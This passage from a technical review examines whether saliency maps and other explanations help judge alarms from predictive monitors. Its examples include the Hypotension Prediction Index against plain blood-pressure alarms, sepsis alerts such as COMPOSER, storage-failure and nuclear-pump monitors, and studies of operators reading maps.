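| Current MAP | Hypotension follows | No hypotension follows | Share followed by hypotension | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 mmHg or below | 55 | 145 | 27.5% | 100% |
| Above 75 mmHg | 45 | 755 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The selection discards the 145 windows in which the pressure was somewhat low and then recovered. In the remaining windows, a MAP of 75 or below always precedes hypotension. A model trained on them can do very well using MAP alone, and learning to use the shape of the wave would add little.

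The same selection also makes the model look better in testing than it is. An alarm that simply sounds at 75 mmHg or below has a sensitivity of 55% with or without the selection. Restoring the discarded windows lowers its specificity from 100% to 84% and its positive predictive value from 100% to 27.5%. The editorial *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics* describes this pattern in the index's published results. At one threshold, the index had a sensitivity of about 55% and a specificity of 100% for hypotension 15 minutes later. Every patient who reached that threshold would then have to become hypotensive, which the editorial calls unlikely in an operating room, where bleeding or a surgeon's hand can change the pressure at any time.

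Most later validation studies repeated the selection, according to Szrama and colleagues. One of these studies concluded that the index outperformed MAP. According to an erratum published almost three years later, the study had dropped the difficult windows when testing the index but kept them when testing MAP.

The selection may not be the whole reason the index follows MAP. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, write only that the selection may have forced the algorithm to learn almost exclusively from MAP. Current pressure could also be the best available predictor. Michard and colleagues cite a systematic review of 21 studies of machine learning for hypotension, in which MAP was often the most important input. They suggest that the recordings lack information a better monitor would need, such as the anesthetic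 dose or what the surgeon is doing. Retraining the index on unselected windows would show how much each explanation contributes.

### What a map could have added

A correlation of 0.99 doesn't prove that the software relies on the average pressure, because the index could depend on something else that falls at the same time. A map can test this, since computing one involves changing the inputs and rerunning the model. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, describe the index as based on logistic regression, in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features:

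$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{23} w_j f_j, \qquad \text{score}_j = w_j\,(f_j - f_j').$$

Here f_j is the current value of feature j, f′_j is its baseline value and w_j is its weight. Anyone with the weights can compute these scores exactly and instantly.

The scores could still be hard to interpret. If a dozen of the 23 features were different measures of how high the pressure is, the map would split the influence of pressure among a dozen entries with different names, and an anesthesiologist could mistake these for detailed information about the circulation. A faithful map of the raw wave could be evenly gray, as with a monitor that responds to frequency, because every reading counts equally toward the average pressure.

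A more useful test would change the mean arterial pressure (MAP) and the shape of the wave separately. Engineers could keep the MAP at 72 mmHg, substitute wave shapes from other patients, and see whether the index stays near 85. Then they could keep the original shape and raise the whole wave by 5 mmHg. If only the second change matters, the index relies on MAP. The test would also identify any wave shapes that do move the index, and developers could check whether the index is more accurate than MAP in those cases.

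No saliency map would have revealed the selection problem, though. A map that ranked low blood pressure highest would have been faithful to the index, and anesthesiologists would have found it plausible, because low pressure often falls further. Showing that the alarm adds little requires comparing it with an alarm based on the top-ranked input alone.

### The index against a plain pressure alarm

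Rellum and colleagues made this comparison by re-analysing recordings from 91 patients, which their hospital in Amsterdam had collected for a prospective study between 2018 and 2020. The recordings contained 448 episodes of hypotension. The clinicians had not seen the index, so it could not have influenced their treatment. An alarm counted as true only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

The device has two kinds of alarm: a sound that plays as soon as the index reaches 85, and a message that pops up if the index stays there for 40 seconds.

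| Alarm | Average warning (minutes) | Episodes missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds | 2.59 | 1.1% | 55.6% |
| Index at 85, immediate | 2.39 | 1.1% | 30.6% |
| MAP below 70 mmHg | 1.75 | 1.4% | 32.1% |
| MAP below 72 mmHg | 2.23 | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| MAP below 75 mmHg | 3.52 | 3.0% | 20.5% |

The extra 25 percentage points in the top row come from the 40-second rule, since the first two rows use the same index and threshold. When Rellum and colleagues applied this rule to the MAP alarms as well, the differences between the index and MAP alarms largely disappeared. As with the ByteDance monitor, a saliency map would not cover this rule, although the rule nearly doubles the positive predictive value.

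The average warning in every row is also shorter than the 5 to 15 minutes the developers designed the index to give. In two and a half minutes, a clinician can give a drug that raises blood pressure but has little time to study an explanation.

Published positive predictive values for the index range from 13% to 62%, partly because, as Michard and colleagues point out, studies count an alarm as false if an anesthesiologist treats the patient and the pressure stays up, even though the warning may have been right. They prefer studies that hide the index from clinicians, and cite one that found 62%. The Amsterdam clinicians couldn't see the index either, but its positive predictive value was 31% or 56%, depending on which alarm was counted. Comparisons between studies therefore mean little unless each study states which alarms it counts.

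### Mixed trials and the case for the index

Trials of the index usually measure hypotension by its time-weighted average, which is how far the MAP is below 65 mmHg, multiplied by how long it stays there and divided by the length of the operation. Six minutes at 55 mmHg in a four-hour operation gives 10 × 6 / 240 = 0.25 mmHg.

In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues (2021) report a randomized trial with 99 patients. The median amount of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg with usual care. Patients in the index group also spent longer with a mean arterial pressure above 100 mmHg (a median of 24 minutes, compared with 11), which the researchers attribute to probable overtreatment. Complications were similar in both groups. They also discuss an earlier trial by Maheshwari and colleagues, in which 214 patients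 had about the same amount of hypotension with and without the index. Clinicians in that trial left more than half of the alarms untreated, compared with 9% in the Tsoumpa trial.

Two retrospective comparisons from Poznan, Poland, had different results. In abdominal surgery, Szrama and colleagues found a median of 0.09 mmHg with the index and 0.31 with another advanced monitor. In aortic surgery, Szrama, Gezela and colleagues (2025), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, found 0.22 and 0.26, a difference that could be due to chance, while the share of time above 100 mmHg doubled from 9% to 18%. Anesthesiologists chose the monitor themselves in both studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

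Preventing hypotension is meant to prevent organ damage. *Hemodynamic management guided by the hypotension* (2025) describes a randomized trial in 28 hospitals that measured kidney injury after abdominal surgery. Michard and colleagues report that the first trial large enough to assess such outcomes, with more than 900 patients, found no reduction in kidney injury, other complications, length of stay or deaths.

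Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) defend the index in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. They respond to the criticism that the original validation worked backward, starting from known episodes and quiet periods and looking at the index some minutes earlier. A forward analysis starts from each value of the index and records what happens next, so it also includes the patients at 72 mmHg who recover. Davies and colleagues re-analyzed data from earlier studies in both ways. This is the right response to the complaint about testing, but it can't undo the selection in the training data, and only an equally strict test of MAP can show whether the index adds anything. Hatib, who led the development of the index, co-wrote the paper with three members of the Amsterdam team, among others, which makes it harder to dismiss the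 Amsterdam comparison as the work of opponents.

A better argument for the index is that a hospital can switch on the 40-second message today, while Rellum and colleagues call a MAP alarm with the same delay theoretical and say that it still needs clinical trials. Another is that a second screen opens with the alarm. Tsoumpa and colleagues describe it as showing measurements such as the volume of blood per heartbeat and the resistance of the vessels. In their trial, a marked fall in the volume per beat called for fluid, low resistance for a drug that narrows the vessels, and weak contraction for a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. The screen doesn't explain the index, but an anesthesiologist can use it to choose a treatment, whereas a faithful map of the index would mostly show her that the pressure is low.

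The screen and the treatment plan could account for much of the benefit in the successful trials, which compared the whole package with other care. None tested the same screen and plan with a plain alarm at 72 mmHg. Michard and colleagues report that studies comparing the two alarm strategies are under way.

### Sepsis alerts with reasons attached

Sepsis alerts draw on many more inputs than one pressure wave, so a list of contributing factors is more informative. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at Johns Hopkins monitors vital signs, laboratory results and clinical notes, and includes an explanation with its alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset et al., 2025) reviews a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within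 three hours than when the alert went unaddressed.

According to the review, the explanations and the system's fit to each ward's routine helped persuade thousands of clinicians to adopt it. The mortality figure can't confirm this because it compares alerts that were answered quickly with alerts that nobody addressed, and clinicians may respond faster to patients whose sepsis is more obvious or easier to treat. To measure the effect of the explanations, a hospital would have to show clinicians the same alerts with and without them.

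A list of contributing factors on every alert could do little for a weak monitor such as the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. Hadweh and colleagues cite an independent validation that found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. At those rates, 88 of every 100 lists would explain a false alarm, and the two-thirds of septic patients whom the model missed would have no list. A list might still help a physician set some alerts aside quickly, for example if an antibiotic order near the top shows that a colleague already suspected an infection.

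### Slow writes before a storage failure

Most explanations of industrial monitors come from the people who built them, whereas the Hypotension Prediction Index had years of outside scrutiny.

Giurgiu and Schumann (2019), in *Explainable Failure Predictions with RNN Classifiers based on Time Series Data*, worked at IBM Research on data from more than 130 storage environments, each with many disks, ports and attached computers. The monitor used 14 days of performance measurements, taken every five minutes, to estimate the chance of a failure in the following three days. A "failure" here was an error message that a device or drive was likely to fail soon, so the monitor predicted another system's warning, whether or not a breakdown followed.

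Giurgiu and Schumann first tried LIME, a widely used method that makes many altered copies of a window, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. For one failing device, LIME ranked jumps in read response time about 12 days before the failure as most important. They rejected this explanation as implausible because they thought recent trouble should matter more than old trouble. But the classifier may have relied on those early jumps, and a removal test on the first day's readings could have checked this.

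They then built a new monitor with the explanation inside it. The software keeps only the moments when a measurement exceeds a limit set by experts, such as a write that takes more than 30 milliseconds, and groups these events into bursts. Each type of event e gets a weight that depends on its age:

$$I_e = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_e-\sigma_e\Delta)}},$$

where Δ is the time from the burst to the end of the three-day prediction period, θ_e is the starting strength and σ_e is the rate of decline. With θ = 2 and σ = 0.5 per day, an event on day 14 has a weight of 0.62 and the same event on day 2 has 0.004. Attention weights then adjust the result for the other events in the burst.

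One device, which had produced 69 events in 15 bursts, had a failure-class probability of 0.87. The last three bursts received about four-fifths of the total weight.

| Start of burst | Measurement above its limit | Number of events | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 11, 20:28 | Write response time | 4 | 0.18 |
| Day 13, 04:08 | Write response time | 2 | 0.34 |
| | Read response time | 4 | 0.10 |
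| Day 14, 22:59 | Peak write response time of the underlying storage | 2 | 0.80 |
| | Write response time | 3 | 0.63 |
| | Read response time | 3 | 0.12 |

An engineer could use this explanation to focus on slow writes late on day 14, particularly in the storage behind the device's front end. Giurgiu and Schumann interpret the combination as a sign of an approaching failure. This is technically plausible, but they do not report that anyone inspected the device or that an engineer confirmed the cause.

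Its faithfulness is uncertain too. The weights add up to about 2.6, well above the probability of 0.87, because they measure how strongly each event enters a summary that a neural network then processes further. They have no sign, so an event with a large weight could in principle have lowered the risk. The emphasis on recent events is also partly a design choice, because the researchers built the model to discount old ones. A slow peak write on day 2 had a weight of 0.025 in a device that stayed healthy, compared with 0.40 for each of those on day 14 in the failing device. This difference does show that the monitor is sensitive to timing, as the researchers claim.

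The paper explains its predictions for three devices in detail, and all three predictions were correct. But the monitor's positive predictive value was only 29%, and the published scores imply that it caught about a fifth of the failures. An engineer would see more than twice as many false alarms as true ones, so she would also need to know what the weights look like for a false alarm. If false alarms also come with slow writes on the last day, the table can't help her distinguish them from true ones.

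### Vibrating pumps in nuclear power plants

In the best industrial case, experts from the plant operator looked at the highlighted readings. *dCNN/dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022), co-written by researchers from the French electricity company EDF, studied the pumps that feed water to the steam generators of nuclear power plants. These pumps sometimes vibrate, and the engineers wanted to know what happens beforehand.

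The team collected all 444 recorded vibrations from France's 1,300-megawatt plants, along with readings from 120 sensors around the pumps, from 75 minutes before each vibration to 5 minutes after it began. Vibrations tend to occur while a plant is changing its power output, so the team added 444 quiet periods from similar power changes and the same mix of years. Otherwise a network could have separated the two classes by detecting power changes, and a faithful map would have shown only the link between power changes and vibrations, which the engineers already knew about.

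dCAM, the team's method, extends the class activation map so that each sensor gets its own score at each moment. To do this, it feeds the sensors to the network in many random orders and merges the resulting maps. Averaged over all the vibrations, nine of the 120 sensors stood out. They measured temperatures inside the pumps and the flow and pressure of the water leaving them. Their scores began to rise about ten minutes before the vibration.

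Boniol and colleagues grouped the highlighted stretches by shape and showed them to the experts. Most of the stretches occurred while the pump was already vibrating. The experts recognized these as the effect of operators raising or lowering the water flow to change the plant's power, which can cause vibrations but is unavoidable. Other stretches came earlier. The experts judged one group of these to be unusual changes in the temperature of a pump's seals and investigated individual examples. The paper describes the early stretches as possible precursors that need careful inspection, but it reports no results from the investigations, so none of them is a confirmed cause.

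That is still more informative than the match between the nine sensors and the experts' knowledge, which is weak evidence by itself because sensors next to a pump would also react to the vibration. The network had data from the five minutes after the vibration began, which a live alarm wouldn't have, so it may have reached its accuracy of up to 89% on held-out data partly by recognizing a vibration in progress. To find out whether the seal temperature gives any warning, the team could end each recording ten minutes before the vibration, retrain the network and measure its accuracy again.

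The team's own tests with planted patterns suggest further caution. With 100 sensors and a pattern that any one sensor could reveal, the network was 96% to 98% accurate, but dCAM scored only 0.20 and 0.31 on the two datasets for locating the pattern, where 1 is perfect. A simpler map that treats each sensor separately scored 0.92 and 0.83. dCAM is meant for patterns that show up only when sensors are compared, and it was clearly better at locating those with 10 or 20 sensors. With 100, the network could barely classify such patterns, and the maps located almost nothing. Averaging over 444 vibrations probably makes the choice of nine sensors more reliable than these figures suggest, but a control-room operator would see a map of a single alarm, which averaging doesn't improve.

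dCAM therefore seems better suited to the engineering office than to the control room. Boniol and colleagues propose using it to build a dictionary of patterns that precede a fault, which experts can examine without time pressure. If they confirm that one of the patterns matters, they could give it its own simple alarm, and the operator wouldn't need a map to understand it.

### A more realistic LIME for rotating machines

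Work on maintenance has since concentrated on improving the explanation methods. *DiffLIME* (Solis-Martin, Galan-Paez and Borrego-Diaz, 2025) addresses unrealistic altered windows. Standard LIME adds random noise to each reading separately, which can destroy the rhythm of a vibration signal.

DiffLIME makes the altered copies with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic signals. The software measures properties of the current signal, such as its main frequencies and its envelope (the outline of its peaks), changes them slightly and generates new signals to match. It then fits LIME's simple formula g to the outputs of the monitor f by minimizing

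$$\sum_{\tilde{x}} \pi(\tilde{x})\,\big(f(\tilde{x})-g(\tilde{x})\big)^2,$$

where each x̃ is an altered copy and π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Because the method works with frequencies and envelopes, an engineer could learn that a certain frequency mattered, which a score for each reading can't show.

Solis-Martin and colleagues tested DiffLIME on several datasets of faults in rotating machinery. Its explanations were more coherent and stable than LIME's, and about the same on selectivity. The monitors in these tests diagnosed faults already present, so the results don't show whether the method would help with a warning of a future breakdown. The metrics also don't measure whether a maintenance engineer who opened the machine would find the problem where the explanation pointed.

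The team trained the diffusion model on synthetic signals built from the properties of real ones, because recordings of faults are scarce. If a pump develops a fault whose vibrations are unlike any of these signals, the altered copies may be unrealistic again, and the engineer would not be able to tell from the explanation.

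## Can a map reveal automatically that the monitor is wrong?

A second program, rather than a person, could read the map. It could check every alarm within milliseconds and warn when the failure-class probability looks unreliable. Researchers have tried this mostly on images, where the correct answer is easy to obtain.

### A network that reads another network's map

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, worked with PilotNet, a network that takes a picture from a car's front camera and outputs a steering-wheel angle. They ran a deliberately undertrained PilotNet on 54,000 pictures, because a well-trained one makes too few mistakes to learn from. For each picture, they recorded the error in the angle and computed a saliency map from the network's internal layers. They then trained a second network of the same design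 to predict the error from the map alone.

An error of more than five degrees counted as unsafe, and the driver would get a warning to take over. For comparison, the team also trained the second network on the camera pictures themselves.

| Steering-wheel angle | Unsafe errors caught from maps | Unsafe errors caught from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

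The maps look much better on gentle bends, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate. A program that warned at random on 42% of all pictures would also catch 42% of the errors, so the map-reading network may simply have warned more often. PilotNet's errors also grew with the sharpness of the turn, so its own output was already a clue to its likely error. Mohseni and colleagues did not test how much of the map-reading network's success came from recognizing sharp turns, or compare the network with any measure of uncertainty.

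The design is harder to apply to a failure monitor. Every driving picture has a correct angle, so a network can learn from the error on every picture. But for a hospital window, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the predicted probability was wrong. Failures are also scarce, and P-WIN's 99 events would be very few for training a network on maps with 550 rows.

### Attribution-based confidence

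Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, also published in 2019, use the map to choose which inputs to disturb. This needs no second network and no training data. If reading x_j has attribution A_j, the software changes it to its baseline value with probability

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}.$$

With integrated gradients and a baseline of zero, A_j/x_j is the average slope of the output along the path to that reading, so the software mostly changes the readings that the output is sensitive to. The probabilities add up to 1, so each altered copy differs from the original in about one reading on average. The confidence is the share of copies for which the model's decision stays the same.

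The idea is that a wrong decision often depends on a few inputs. In one example, a sticker on a photograph of a sailing boat makes a network classify the image as a banana. When the software masks the inputs with the highest attributions in copies of the image, the network classifies many of the copies as a boat again. Without the sticker, the classification remains "boat" after the same masking.

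Jha and colleagues tested the method only on images. For a network trained on handwritten digits, confidence was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, 19% of pictures of clothes and 26% of pictures of letters. A cutoff at 0.85 would reject most of the unfamiliar pictures, but also 30% of the digits.

On a monitor, the result would depend on how many readings provide the same evidence. In the earlier example, either of two pressure sensors can raise the alarm. If only sensor A reads abnormal, returning it to baseline always stops the alarm, so the confidence is 0. This low confidence is a useful warning if A is broken, but it casts doubt on a true alarm if B is broken. A slipped blood-pressure cuff causes the opposite problem. It may record thirty low values in a row, so the alarm persists when one of them is changed, and the confidence is close to 1. Developers could reduce this problem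 by replacing whole signals instead of single readings.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers the method as a safeguard during operation. It notes that developers would have to justify assuming that the attributions are accurate, and that a system would probably also need a separate check on its operating environment.

### Tracking attributions over months

A program can also compare this month's maps with those from the period when the monitor worked well. This might reveal a failed sensor or a changed population before enough outcomes are known to measure accuracy, but it can't identify which individual alarms are wrong. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes an emergency-department model trained before COVID. Its performance fell during the pandemic, and SHAP values tracked over time showed that the importance of respiratory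 variables had changed.

Attributions can reveal changes in the inputs that don't alter the distribution of the outputs. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives the example of a model that adds two inputs, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the distribution of the outputs stays the same, but the distribution of the attributions changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that monitoring attributions detected changed inputs better than the alternatives on synthetic data.

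In this example, though, a check on each input would also find the change. If the nitrogen generator's oxygen sensor sticks at one value, software can detect without any attributions that the reading has not changed for an hour. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a real case at the Israeli health organization Clalit, which monitored the inputs of a model that predicts hospital admission. In mid-2023 the software detected a shift in the values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. A simulation showed that after 18 months the shift would have changed the predicted risk by more than 1% for about one patient in a hundred. Attributions are more useful for deciding which shifts matter. When dozens of P-WIN's 550 inputs drift at once, an engineer could start with those that most influence the output.

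Stable attributions are weak evidence that a monitor still works. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, perturbed the inputs of models trained on tabular data on credit, crime and household spending. The SHAP values could stay stable while the models became unreliable and false positives rose for some groups of people. This may be partly because the comparison used the ranking of the top features, which doesn't change if all the scores grow or shrink together. Their framework therefore calls for an audit if any of several checks fails, including a check on the inputs and an estimate of accuracy from the model's own probabilities.

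Some changes can't show up in the maps. Suppose a plant fits stronger valves, so that a pressure pattern that used to precede a breakdown is now harmless. The monitor and its readings are the same as before, so the maps are too, but the alarms are now false. Operators can discover this only by checking the alarms against outcomes.

Attributions can also shift while a model performs well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them in California and Vietnam. In Vietnam, one network's maps became less concentrated on the chest for four of ten findings, but its average ranking score across all ten rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the Vietnamese labels were more accurate.

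Few recent tests use time series. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in SHAP values to diagnose why supply-chain forecasts deteriorate, and reports that these changes guide repairs better than forecast errors alone. A search found no tests from 2025 or 2026 on hospital or industrial monitors.

### Measuring doubt without a map

The simplest measure of doubt is the failure-class probability itself, which already ranks the alarms at no extra cost.

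Another measure is disagreement among several models. Engineers train, say, five copies of the monitor from different random starting points. If their outputs for a window are 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.62, all five indicate a moderate risk. If the outputs are 0.95, 0.15, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.80, the average is still 0.60, but the training data evidently didn't determine how to treat such a window. Five runs also take less computation than most maps. A single network can give a similar measure if software adds randomness to its calculations. *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018) did this over 30 runs per case and withheld the prediction when the results varied too much. On heart traces, *A Simple Probabilistic Model for Uncertainty Estimation* (2018) reduced the number of misclassified recordings from 58 to 16 by removing uncertain predictions.

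These measures also fail. Five models trained on the same records can make the same error, and all five would probably mistake a slipped cuff for low blood pressure. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) studied models that classify the conditions of intensive care patients and can pass uncertain cases to a doctor. The models often gave high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to wrong ones, especially for conditions with few examples. Since failures are usually a rare class too, developers should test measures of doubt separately on them.

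### How COMPOSER declines to judge

Conformal prediction, as the sepsis monitor COMPOSER uses it, tests whether a case resembles the data on which the monitor learned. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe the procedure. A network first compresses each hour's data into a short list of numbers, h. The software stores two reference sets of such lists, one from septic and one from non-septic patients. It then scores how unusual a list is compared with the others in a set:

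$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(h_i, h_j).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and lower when they differ, so a higher η means a more unusual case. With M reference cases, the new case gets

$$p_{\text{conf}} = \frac{\text{number of reference cases with } \eta_i \ge \eta_{\text{new}}}{M}.$$

If 30 of 1,000 reference cases are at least as unusual as the new one, this value is 0.03. COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" if the value is 0.05 or less for both sets. Otherwise it calculates the risk of sepsis.

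Across six groups of patients in intensive care and emergency departments, COMPOSER declined to judge about 20% of non-septic windows and 8% of septic ones. It typically rejected every septic window for about 1% of septic patients. In one hospital's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network.

That is a reduction of 85%, but it can't all be credited to the conformal test, because COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements and the simpler network does not. The paper's figures for the simpler network are also inconsistent. The network's specificity was 67% and about 3% of windows were septic, so its positive predictive value per window could not have exceeded 9%. The paper reports 23.0%, nearly the same as COMPOSER's 24.3%. It may have counted alarms differently for specificity and predictive value.

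A conformal test detects unfamiliar cases, but familiar cases can also cause false alarms. Even after COMPOSER set aside unfamiliar windows, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 38%. About half of its false alarms came from patients who resembled septic ones. These patients had other serious problems or developed sepsis later, and they included people with a suspected infection but no organ failure.

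An "indeterminate" label also leaves the nurse without a risk estimate, and Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how she should treat such a patient. She might take the absence of an alarm as reassurance. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful predictions from clinicians reduced harm overall but increased false negatives.

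COMPOSER has since run in two emergency departments in San Diego. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that COMPOSER's introduction was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure the conformal test's contribution.

### Does the map add anything?

A map can seem to detect false alarms when it only repeats information already in the probability. For example, a program might sort 100 alarms by whether the map concentrates on a few readings or spreads across many.

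| Failure-class probability | Concentrated map | Diffuse map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 15 of 30 alarms true (50%) | 5 of 10 true (50%) |
| Below 0.8 | 1 of 10 true (10%) | 5 of 50 true (10%) |
| All alarms | 16 of 40 true (40%) | 10 of 60 true (17%) |

The bottom row makes the map look valuable, but among alarms with similar probabilities it makes no difference. The decisive test is therefore whether the map improves the prediction of errors once the probability and the other measures of doubt are known. Researchers can fit two formulas for the chance that an alarm is true,

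$$s_1 = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 m + \beta_2 g), \qquad s_2 = \sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 m + \gamma_2 g + \gamma_3 E),$$

and compare them on new cases. Here σ turns a sum into a probability, m is the distance of the model's output from the alarm threshold, g is another measure of doubt and E is a number that summarizes the map.

Chapagai and colleagues ran this test on chest X-rays, with 303,768 decisions from each of two networks. Their g was how much mirroring the image changed the output. Their E was the share of the attribution that fell on the chest, divided by the chest's share of the image. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were false, so there were many errors to detect.

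The measure of success was the chance that a correct finding scores higher than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding E raised this figure by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any of the three sites. For one network in Vietnam, adding E lowered the figure by 0.023. At the American hospital, findings with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, so the formula lowered their scores. In Vietnam the relationship was reversed. Refitting the formula with Vietnamese labels corrected the sign but gave no clear improvement.

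Refitting produced gains of 0.024 to 0.052 for findings the networks had missed, in three of the four comparisons at the new sites. A monitor's developers might therefore find maps more useful for reviewing periods without an alarm than for checking alarms, but they would need labeled cases from their own site.

These results cover only images and one summary of the map. A network that takes the whole map as input, like the one in the steering study, might detect patterns that E does not capture. Nobody appears to have published the same test for a hospital or industrial monitor, so the X-ray study is the best available evidence. It gives developers little reason to expect the map to help much.

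### Why a confidently wrong monitor can have a normal map

When a monitor is confidently wrong, something in the window looked to it like strong evidence of a failure. The map marks that evidence just as it would in a true alarm. For some networks this follows from the arithmetic. If a network averages its detectors over T time steps and then weights them to get the log-odds z, its class activation map M(t), before the software discards negative values, satisfies

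$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} M(t) = z - b,$$

where b is a constant. With b = −3 and z = 1, the average of the map is 4 whether the alarm is true or false. For a given baseline, the output also fixes the total of the scores from integrated gradients or Shapley values. Only the arrangement of the scores can differ between a true and a false alarm, and Chapagai and colleagues found that false findings usually had their evidence in the chest, just as correct ones did. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) adds that many attribution methods rely on the model's own confidence, so a model with unreasonable confidence can also produce unreasonable maps.

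The evidence of an error may also be in readings the monitor doesn't use. When a blood pressure cuff slips, its reading falls, but the pressure wave from a tube in the artery stays normal. If the monitor relies only on the cuff, a faithful map highlights the cuff and leaves the arterial reading blank, exactly as it would if the patient's pressure had really fallen. A simple rule that compares the two readings would catch the error, because it doesn't depend on what the monitor learned to use.

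Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, argue that the inputs to which an image classifier is most sensitive may not be the ones that caused its mistake. They score the network's internal parameters instead. Switching off about 30 of the highest-scoring filters (small groups of parameters that detect patterns) corrected 12% of the misclassified images. But the scores depend on the true label, which nobody has when an alarm sounds. Engineers could use such a method afterwards to investigate why the monitor raised a false alarm.

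## Do operators judge alarms better when they see the map?

Unlike a program that reads the map, an operator can notice a leaking hose or ask the patient how he feels. Researchers have tested whether maps help people use such knowledge, though mostly with images rather than readings over time.

### What an operator can learn from a map

Prescience is a system that warns anesthesiologists of hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) during surgery. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues built it from the records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals and described it in a 2017 preprint, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*. In one example, the odds of hypoxemia in the next five minutes were 2.4 times the typical odds. The display split this into factors that multiply together: 1.9 for a high body mass index, 1.4 for a small volume of gas per breath,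 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else. The factors come from Shapley values computed on the log-odds, which add on that scale and so multiply on the odds.

An anesthesiologist who sees breath volume near the top can check the tube that measures it. If the tube is loose, she can fix it and set the alarm aside. If she reduced the breath volume on purpose a minute ago, she already knows why the risk rose. Prescience learned from operations in which anesthesiologists intervened throughout, so it estimates the risk under usual care. Lundberg and colleagues expect the explanations to help doctors recognize when a risk estimate depends on their own actions.

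A map can also show that an estimate depends on a factor that has little to do with the patient. Prescience's estimates before surgery depended partly on which of the two hospitals the patient was in, probably because one is a major trauma center with sicker patients. An anesthesiologist at the trauma center who is preparing a healthy person for a minor operation could reasonably discount that factor.

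But a map can't show a measurement that the monitor never received. When Lundberg and colleagues asked anesthesiologists which factors mattered most before surgery, lung disease came second and asthma fourth. The hospital records captured both poorly, and neither was important in Prescience. The explanation for a patient with asthma might therefore omit the asthma, and a doctor could conclude that it doesn't matter in this case.

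Displays also usually show no map when the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor in the first section's worked example missed 4 of 20 failures, and with such a display the operator would have no map to examine in those four windows. Prescience avoids this problem by showing its risk estimate and explanation throughout the operation, but a list of reassuring factors could make a missed case look safe.

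### How much should an implausible map count?

Suppose an operator judges whether each map looks plausible. The worked example had 16 true and 49 false alarms in 1,000 windows, so 10,000 windows would give 160 true and 490 false alarms, which keeps the counts below whole. If maps look implausible for 10% of true alarms and 40% of false ones, the alarms divide as follows.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
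|---|---|---|---|
| Map looks implausible | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| Map looks plausible | 144 | 294 | 33% |
| All alarms | 160 | 490 | 25% |

An implausible map lowers the chance that the alarm is true from 25% to about 8%. In odds, the calculation is

$$\frac{16}{49}\times\frac{0.10}{0.40} \approx 0.08,$$

where the first fraction is the odds before she looks at the map and the second compares how often true and false alarms have implausible maps. A plausible map raises the chance only to 33%, because 60% of the false alarms have plausible maps too.

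If the operator dismisses every alarm with an implausible map, she has a third fewer alarms to deal with but misses a tenth of the true ones. She and the monitor together then catch 72% of failures instead of 80%. A plant with a spare pump might accept that, but an intensive care unit probably would not. If the monitor could also catch 72% of failures at a higher alarm threshold, with fewer than 294 false alarms, she would gain nothing by reading the maps.

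An implausible map is informative only if it appears at different rates for true and false alarms. If 40% of true alarms also had implausible maps, the chance would stay at 25% whatever the map looked like. Implausible maps could even be more common for true alarms. For example, the sepsis monitor that reacts to blood-test orders might produce its oddest maps for patients who really are getting worse. A hospital would have to measure both rates for its own monitor and staff. None of the experiments below measured them, but some measured whether people made better decisions.

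### A risk estimate and its explanation together

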